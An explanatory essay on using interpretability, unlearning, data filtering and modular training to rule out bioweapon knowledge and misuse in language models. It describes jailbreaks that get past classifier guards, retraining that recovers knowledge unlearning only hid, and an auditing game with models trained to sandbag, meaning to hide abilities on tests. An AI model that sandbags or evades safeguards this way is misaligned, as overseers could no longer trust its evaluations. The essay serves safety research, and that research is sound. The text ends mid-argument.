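# Using interpretability to rule out dangerous knowledge and misuse in AI models

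## What Amodei claimed, and what ruling out a danger would require

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its abilities come from training on an enormous body of text, not from code that developers write by hand. Training sets the billions of numerical parameters, called weights, that determine the model's predictions. The text includes a good deal of biology, chemistry and computer security, so a model may learn things that would help someone build a weapon. Before they release a model, developers would like to know what dangerous knowledge it has and to be confident that it won't share that knowledge with someone who means harm.

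Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings rather than its outputs. Researchers call it "mechanistic" when it aims to explain the computation itself. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that progress in this field could help with both problems. Anthropic makes the Claude models and runs one of the larger interpretability teams.

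### The claim

Amodei writes that worries about misuse start with how "very difficult" developers find it to reliably keep a model from holding dangerous information or giving it away. He does not say it is impossible. Developers can put filters on a model, but there are a huge number of ways to jailbreak it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or a role-play. The only way to discover that a jailbreak exists is to try it and see it work. If people could look inside the models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks", and might also learn which dangerous things a model knows.

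Amodei qualified both parts of the promise with "might". Blocking every jailbreak is a much stronger claim than characterizing what a model knows, because it requires a guarantee about inputs that nobody has written yet, not just an inventory of the model's knowledge.

A footnote limits the argument to models that a company serves from its own computers. Amodei notes that when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, people can simply remove the guardrails. Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would do little to prevent misuse of these open-weight models, because an attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak.

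The essay's practical goal is more modest than "all". Amodei wants a "brain scan" for models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. A scan that detects most problems would be very useful, but it couldn't certify that a given problem is absent, and the essay doesn't explain how to get from such a scan to that guarantee.

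### Activations, features and probes

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its many layers, it then computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. For example, given "The ferry left at noon", it computes one list for "ferry" at the first layer, another at the second, and so on. People can't tell what these numbers mean just by reading them.

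A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It becomes active on text that mentions the bridge, in many languages, and on pictures of it. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found a feature related to the production of biological weapons.

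To find features they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations $x$ as a sum of directions from a big dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalizes both the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the feature activity, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Fewer than 300 features, out of as many as 34 million, were active on a typical token. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

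A linear probe, by contrast, tests for a concept the researcher picks in advance. To build one for virology, a researcher might collect a thousand passages about viruses and a thousand about cooking, record the model's activations $x$ on each, and fit weights $w$ so that the score $w \cdot x$ is high for the virus passages and low for the cooking passages. The fitted probe can then score new text. Probes are simple and take little compute, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out two limits. A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for and could label cleanly. It also detects only a correlation, so the activations may carry information about viruses that the model never uses in producing its answer.

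### Why a partial catalogue can't show absence

Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That puts coverage at about 3% at best. Even this is an overestimate, because the 30 million is the size of the dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues report that roughly 65% of its entries never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so put coverage closer to 1%, and they all describe a single layer in the middle of the model.

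Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model therefore knew about boroughs for which they found no feature. The missing features are mostly for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens of training text. Even a dictionary that large may have no feature for a particular concept, because a model can represent the concept by combining other features, such as one for large non-capital cities and one for New York state to represent New York City.

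Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and pioneered this line of research, took the point further in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Claude knows about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but the dictionary had features only for some of the city's neighbourhoods. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times more features remained to be found, and thought the rarest might be effectively impossible to resolve. He called them the "dark matter" of neural networks. This makes it harder to rule out dangerous knowledge of biology, where the dangerous part is presumably an obscure step in a protocol and not the general idea of a virus.

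Showing that a concept is present and showing that it is absent depend on different measures, both of which Anthropic defines in the same collection. Specificity is the chance that a concept is present when its feature fires. Sensitivity is the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present. An auditor needs high specificity to show presence, and researchers can check it by reading the texts on which the feature fires. Showing absence requires high sensitivity, which is harder to measure because someone must first find all the places where the feature should have fired.

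Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model holds one particular dangerous concept, and has a catalogue covering 3% of the model's concepts, chosen without regard to danger. If the auditor searches the catalogue and finds nothing, that chance drops only to about 49%. With 60% coverage it would drop to 29%, and getting it down to 1% would take 99% coverage. Knowledge of a whole subject is easier to detect. If virology took up a hundred features, a 3% catalogue that sampled them independently would have a 95% chance of including at least one. So a catalogue can be fairly reliable for checking whether a model has any grasp of a subject, and still fail to show whether it knows the one step that matters.

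Better catalogues would improve these numbers, but the difficulty applies to any tool. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the same problem for a different danger, deception, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He writes that researchers can find evidence for or against a hypothesis, but that rigorously proving a model has no machinery for deception seems incredibly hard, because they could have missed it.

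### Three things "ruled out" can mean

People tend to treat evidence for one of three safety claims as if it settled another. The claims are that a model lacks some knowledge, that it can't use the knowledge to help anyone, and that it will never give that help, whatever a person types.

The claim about knowledge has the clearest definition, which comes from research on unlearning. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term, defines a model trained on data $D$ as having unlearned a part $F$ of that data when it is approximately equivalent to a model trained on $D$ without $F$. If training without $F$ would make a model worse at some useful task, unlearning $F$ must make it worse at that task too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related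 distinction between removing the influence of data from a model's parameters and suppressing information in its outputs. Either could explain why a model fails a biology quiz.

Dangerous knowledge also extends beyond any list of documents. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes undoing the effect of particular examples from removing the whole body of material they came from, and safety requires the second. Good evidence would therefore include either a reliable record of the training data or a close match with a model that never saw the material, along with determined attempts to recover the knowledge.

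Whether a model can help someone is a separate question, because the answer depends on the person and on what other resources they have. A model might recite facts about pathogens but be useless to a beginner who doesn't know which facts matter. Conversely, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model that has lost knowledge of a specific chemical synthesis may rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge it kept. Evidence about whether a model can help has to come from elicitation, which means prompting or training the model to bring out the most it can do, and from trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

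The claim about behaviour is the hardest, because it covers every possible input. It takes the form "for all inputs $x$, the output on $x$ gives no dangerous help", and a single counterexample refutes it. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of these inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different prompts that are just 100 tokens long. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random and none of them fails, the failure rate on prompts drawn that way is probably below one in a thousand. That gives limited assurance against attackers, who search for prompts that fail and keep the ones they find.

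The case for interpretability is strongest here. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Someone who understands a network's mechanisms can rule out an output even on inputs nobody has tried, just as an engineer who knows how a lock works can say which keys won't open it. But this requires a complete account of every route to the dangerous output, and a catalogue of 1% to 3% of the concepts falls far short of that.

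The claims also differ in whom they protect against. If a model can't help, no input will make it help, and publishing its weights doesn't add to that particular risk. A model that can help but always refuses is safe only while the refusal stays in place, which is why Amodei's footnote about open weights matters so much.

### How developers rule out danger in practice

Developers can't wait for a complete account, so they test what models do. Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger protections for models that reach them. One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The model then needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections.

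Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published with the models in May 2025, divides its tests into two kinds. A "rule-out" evaluation is one that any model with the dangerous capability should pass, so a model that fails presumably lacks it. A "rule-in" evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and usually requires trials with people. A rule-out result is only as reliable as the testers' efforts to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic gave the models tools, refined its prompts after failures and, where it could, tested versions without safeguards so that a refusal wouldn't be mistaken for an inability.

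The most telling test was a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports these results:

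| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times fell below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, which seems right given the small groups and wide margins of error.

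Anthropic also tested the models' knowledge with 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models scored almost the same, even though Opus 4 helped people considerably more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had given an uplift of only 1.53 times. Anthropic warns that the grading was unreliable, so the comparison is loose.

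Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one long virology task, where a score above 0.80 counted towards ruling the danger in, and 0.72 on another. Outside experts saw substantially higher risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, and serious errors in others. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Anthropic would release Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. The company "could not rule out the need" for these protections, though it hadn't determined that the model needed them. It added that such determinations take longer as models get closer to a threshold. It released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. None of the CBRN evaluations in the system card examined the model's internals.

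The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifier guards, which are separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an earlier version, which guarded eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic set the challenge to look for universal jailbreaks, its term for strategies that work across most questions in a subject. Of the 339 people who got past the guards on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work each.

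The challenge produced 339 counterexamples to the claim that "no input will ever work". Anthropic, however, interprets its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, explicitly not safeguards that are 100% effective, and it expects new vulnerabilities to emerge. The guards also leave the model's knowledge intact, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without them. This is one reason ASL-3 includes measures against theft of the weights.

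## Removing biology knowledge and checking whether it is gone

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would protect against both jailbreaks and misuse of stolen weights. In 2024, unlearning looked like a practical way to do this, partly because researchers now had a public test for it.

### A test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it

The test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions cost over $200,000 to develop. Publishing truly dangerous questions would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the withheld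 questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that scores on the public questions reflect hazardous knowledge.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes an existing model, meaning that it trains the model further, on two sets of text. For biology, the "forget" set consists of research papers like those behind the questions, and the "retain" set is ordinary Wikipedia text. Let $h(t)$ be the model's activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ the activations of an untouched copy. Training then minimizes

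$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ balances the two parts. The first part pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless point, which makes it hard for later layers to process them. The second part keeps the activations on other text where they were. RMU changes the weights of only three layers.

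Scores on the biology questions fell close to the 25% that guessing would give, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, barely moved:

| Model | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

The method wasn't very precise. Zephyr-7B also lost much of its introductory virology, which a developer would want to keep.

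A low score might only mean that the model no longer outputs knowledge it still contains, so Li and colleagues also tested the unlearned model's activations. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on half the questions to pick the right answer from the activations, then scored it on the other half. The probes scored only slightly above chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". An automated jailbreak search supported this conclusion. On one question from each subject, it extracted the answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

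Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues are more cautious, writing that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They left fine-tuning attacks out of their threat model because a company serving a model from its own computers can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning.

### Retraining brought the answers back

The cautious reading proved correct. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test that distinguishes removing information from suppressing it. They made a model unlearn a list of twentieth-century events and their years, which was one of their datasets, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and asked it about 157 others.

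Knowing the year of one event doesn't tell you the year of an unrelated one, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the 157 answers. If the model now gives them, they must have still been in the weights after unlearning, which had only stopped the model from using them. Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with made-up people and random birth years. A model with no earlier training on these birth years reached at most 31% accuracy after the same retraining.

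Deeb and Roger applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then gave the unlearned models and the original the same retraining and compared them. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the original's accuracy. This held even on a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions, so that one answer wouldn't give away another. For the facts about dates, they also increased the strength of RMU until the model's performance on other material collapsed, and retraining still restored much of the knowledge that RMU had supposedly removed.

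The birthdays were a partial exception, with recovery staying below 35% for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning before removing them, so studies that add new facts and then delete them may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

The paper also defines removal strictly. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had really removed the date, the final weights would be the same, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the mutual information $I(U(\theta); Y)$ must be zero.

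Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, and retraining can show that knowledge remains but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't recover the rest. They built a model that hid particular birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. This result supports the test, though a more natural form of hiding might behave differently. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work well for skills such as coding, where practice on one task helps with others.

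Accuracy on WMDP is still a common measure of forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models and preserves slightly more general knowledge. We can't tell from scores like these whether the newer method removes more knowledge or just hides it better.

### What a probe near chance leaves open

Probes could find almost nothing in a model that still had most of its knowledge because they read activations, while the knowledge is in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes aren't powerful enough to detect it there. RMU makes the problem worse because the first part of its loss is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same activations, $c\,u$, and a probe can't use identical activations to determine which answer is right. So RMU trains a model to pass this check, although nobody designed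 it to.

There would be a statistical gap even if a probe could read everything. Suppose a probe scores 26% on all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74 / 1273}$, or 1.2 percentage points, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 28.4%. If the probe can read the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75\,k$$

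A score of 28.4% corresponds to $k \approx 4.5\%$, or about 58 questions whose answers the model knows. The best single estimate is 17, and zero also fits the data, but an auditor who has to rule out dangerous knowledge can't exclude the possibility that the model knows 58.

This example understates the uncertainty because it leaves no questions for training the probe. Li and colleagues scored their probe on half the test, about 636 biology questions. With that many, a score of 26% would have an upper limit of 29.4%, so the probe could be recovering about 75 answers across the full set rather than guessing them. Adding questions lowers the limit slowly. Even if the probe scored exactly 25%, it would take about 12,800 questions to bring the limit on recovered answers down to 1%, which is still 128 questions.

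The 25% baseline is doubtful too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that knew no virology but could spot such patterns might score well above 25%. If an unlearned model scores 31%, unlearning may have disrupted its ability to read the question at all, rather than made it resemble a model that never studied the subject.

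A linear probe also misses knowledge that the activations encode non-linearly. A probe at one layer misses what appears only at another, so Li and colleagues probed every layer. No probe can find knowledge that the test doesn't cover, and WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous material.

Probes can still find knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues showed this in *Inside-Out* (2025), using three open-weight models and about 1,700 questions on facts such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often a scoring method ranked the right one higher. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, the B58. Ranking answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would produce them favoured "BMW" and got 3 of 8 pairs right. A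 linear probe on the same model's activations got all 8 right.

Across the three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method that used only the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts, so a model can have knowledge that repeated questioning doesn't reveal. Nobody had trained these models to hide what they knew, which would be a harder case.

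Gekhman and colleagues needed only one successful probe to make their point. They describe the space of possible internal readouts as vast and didn't search it for the best one. Showing that knowledge is absent would require some assurance about every possible readout.

### Using interpretability to choose what to change

Researchers can use interpretability to decide what to change in a model, instead of using it to check for leftover knowledge afterwards. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) does this by clamping features, and criticizes RMU for making weight changes that are not interpretable. Clamping a feature means holding its activity at a fixed value while the model runs. A developer can see which concept the clamp affects, but the original weights still contain the knowledge, and anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp.

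In *Forgetting That Sticks* (May 2026), Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu took a different approach and edited the weights directly. They started from the problem that unlearning can weaken when a model is compressed. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, known as 4-bit quantization. Sadhu and colleagues tested six earlier unlearning methods, though not RMU, on Llama 3.1 8B. The gradient-based methods that clearly lowered the WMDP biology score lost part of their effect after compression, with accuracy rising by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. Other methods survived compression only because they had barely changed the model. Across a wider set of experiments, those methods lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points.

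Unlearning usually spreads its changes over all 8 billion weights, and the need to preserve general performance limits the typical change to about $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$. When the model is compressed, the smallest gap between rounding levels is about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$, some 380 times larger, so most weights round to the same values they would have had without unlearning. Rounding can't add biology knowledge, so any that returns must have been in the model already. Compression can therefore unintentionally do what Deeb and Roger's test does on purpose, which is to reveal knowledge that unlearning didn't remove.

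The paper's own method, MANSU, first uses circuit attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network causally contributes to an answer. It uses 50 examples to select the ten layers that matter most for processing the material to be forgotten. It then changes only weights in those layers, about 3.2% of the model, and spares the weights that matter most for other text. Finally, it enlarges any change that rounding would erase. After compression, accuracy on the biology questions fell by a further 4 points instead of recovering, and the MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original.

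However, the changes last because of the enforced minimum size, not the attribution, which determines where the damage occurs. By the paper's calculation, a method that relied on concentrating its changes to make them last would have to confine them to fewer than 0.001% of the weights.

Sadhu and colleagues also propose running the attribution again after unlearning, to see whether the pathway behind the answers has collapsed. Their measure is 0 if the pathway is intact and about 1 if unlearning has dismantled it. MANSU scored 1.14, but a version that edited an equally large, randomly chosen part of the network scored 0.74, so much of the score seems to come from disruption of any kind. The measure also covers only the pathways that the first attribution found, so it can't detect a second copy of the knowledge elsewhere.

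### Knowledge the model never learned

Data filtering keeps the material out of training, so it doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the text was filtered using terms drawn from 24,453 biology papers that the makers of WMDP had collected. The stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. A looser filter, used in a later phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could let harmless ones through. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

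The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. To stop the models from exploiting patterns in the answer options, O'Brien and colleagues also scored each option without showing the others. On that version of the biology test, the filtered models performed at chance.

The retraining test was much harsher than Deeb and Roger's, because the attacker had the forbidden material itself. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, whereas others have undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. A more informative comparison used ordinary Wikipedia articles as the retraining text. This undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles activations on harmful text much as RMU does, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores.

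O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand training steps is not a large number in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good training material to be harder. The models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, so the result may not carry over to much more capable ones.

Filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences worked when someone both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for such text could read it without the model. A novice might still benefit from having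 a model explain it.

When developers filter the training data, their assurance comes from how they trained the model rather than from inspecting it afterwards. The filter may still miss relevant documents, but people can read documents much more easily than activations. Filtering also doesn't establish what a model might work out from the harmless biology left in the data.

### Knowledge kept in removable parts

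Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but that would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several such models from one training run. The method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), came out of a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic in July 2026. It builds on earlier methods, including SGTM, that control which weights learn from which text.

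For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. Training updates the module more often than the general weights, and sometimes freezes the general weights entirely, so most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model performs well with or without it. A developer can later delete the virology module from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory.

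In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting a module removed the capability nearly as well as never training on the data. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the dangerous material. GRAM and data filtering both resisted this retraining well, but a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models, returned almost to the level of one trained on everything. A simpler alternative, which trains a filtered model and then adds small removable adapters, did about as well as GRAM in this test but worse when several adapters were active at once.

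GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, so a filter would let unlabelled virology through as general text. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module switched on, and the virology module still absorbed much of the relevant knowledge. Deleting that module removed more of the capability than filtering did. This matters because no developer can label a real training set perfectly.

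Anyone who stole the full model with all its modules would still get the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

The tested models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, models without the virology module fell further behind models trained on all the data, as measured by how much training a full-data model would need to reach the same performance. But even without the module, larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms than smaller ones.

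## Telling a missing capability from a hidden one

A model that scores badly on a biology test may lack the knowledge, or it may be sandbagging (performing below its true ability). Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, with a shallow unlearning method that leaves the ability in place. Someone could also train a model to fail tests for dangerous capabilities, and a future model might fail them strategically.

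### An audit with a known answer

Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a game to test whether auditors can tell a missing capability from a hidden one. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, modified to hide abilities. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, came from different models and hid nothing, though Baobab and Maple had harmless writing quirks. A blue team of similar size were the auditors.

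For each sandbagging model, the red team had a password that restored its performance, which proved that the model had the ability. Real auditors have no such password. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. Cedar underperformed on many of them, and Oak only on the hacking puzzles.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had 80 more and could also train the models. They could compare each model with a small one they knew to be harmless, but not with the version it came from. To win, they had to assign at least a 90% chance of sandbagging to both sandbagging models and at most a 50% chance to every harmless one. A referee also had to score the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

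| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Auditors' estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling every model harmless. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates to meet the winning thresholds, so the estimates are weak evidence of how sure they were.

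Yew was an especially awkward false alarm because it was the harmless comparison model with extra layers added that did nothing. The auditors had expected a more capable model, so they thought its ordinary mistakes were deliberate.

### What transcripts, probes and training contributed

In the first phase, the auditors relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's answers treated a score of 49.9% as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was close to half.

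The auditors also tried a range of prompts to raise the models' scores. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Cedar gained less than Yew. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points, which correctly made the auditors suspicious, but they were even more suspicious of its results on the reasoning test, where it wasn't sandbagging.

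These methods had worked better in a 40-hour trial game with five simpler models. The auditors identified one of the two sandbagging models from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and did not accuse any harmless models.

The auditors' linear probes did better on Cedar. They trained the probes to distinguish a model's activations when told to play an honest character from its activations when told to play a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had trusted the probes more, but they couldn't tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else. Baobab's harmless quirks also raised the probes' scores.

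The auditors tested each probe's sensitivity by telling the model to do badly on purpose and checking whether the probe's score rose. Oak's score didn't rise, so they disregarded its probe. This kept them from treating a low score as evidence that Oak was hiding nothing.

After the game, when the answers were known, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak. They found active features related to errors, hedging and refusal, which might have looked like evidence that the models were hiding capabilities. But an auditor could easily have suspected the original Llama model too, because its most active feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though it hadn't refused anything.

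Training was the most useful method. The auditors took one transcript of a Claude model solving a task, trained the audited model on it repeatedly, and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar's scores rose above even the level its password unlocked, which is why the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, but when Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

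The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than uncover what Oak was hiding. Training also raised the scores of harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because they could copy winning moves against an opponent that always played the same way. A gain from training therefore doesn't show that a model was sandbagging.

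Training on the wrong task can also fail to reveal a hidden ability. Training Cedar on one test generally raised its scores on others, but training Oak on other tests barely raised its hacking score. Teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't uncover the hidden abilities either. An auditor looking for a narrow biological capability might therefore need a correct demonstration of that exact task, which is dangerous to write and store.

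Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models, counting the trial game, with a single audit team, and they give no error rates. Cedar and Oak were the only sandbagging models in the main game, and training exposed both. A method that worked on 22% of such models would still have a one in twenty chance of exposing both. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons, which might perform well whenever they recognize training and sandbag elsewhere.

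### Estimating the worst case by further training

When a model is accused of sandbagging, it matters whether a gain in performance came from uncovering an ability or teaching it. The distinction matters much less when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, particularly one whose weights anyone can download and train, because the developer needs to know how capable a determined person could make it.

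OpenAI took this approach in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles.

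The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This test doesn't require interpreting the model's activations. It also depends less on the model's cooperation than an ordinary exam does, although a model that resisted training could still distort the result. But it measures only what one team achieved with its data, methods and computing power. A better-equipped attacker might get further, so the result is a lower bound on the worst case, and the developer has to argue that the worst case isn't much higher.

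### Why finding nothing proves little

Interpretability would be more valuable if it could supply the missing upper bound on a model's capabilities. Nanda doubts that it can prove that a capability is absent, for three reasons. Dictionaries of features are incomplete, and researchers can misread the features they do find. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't measure how much they have missed.

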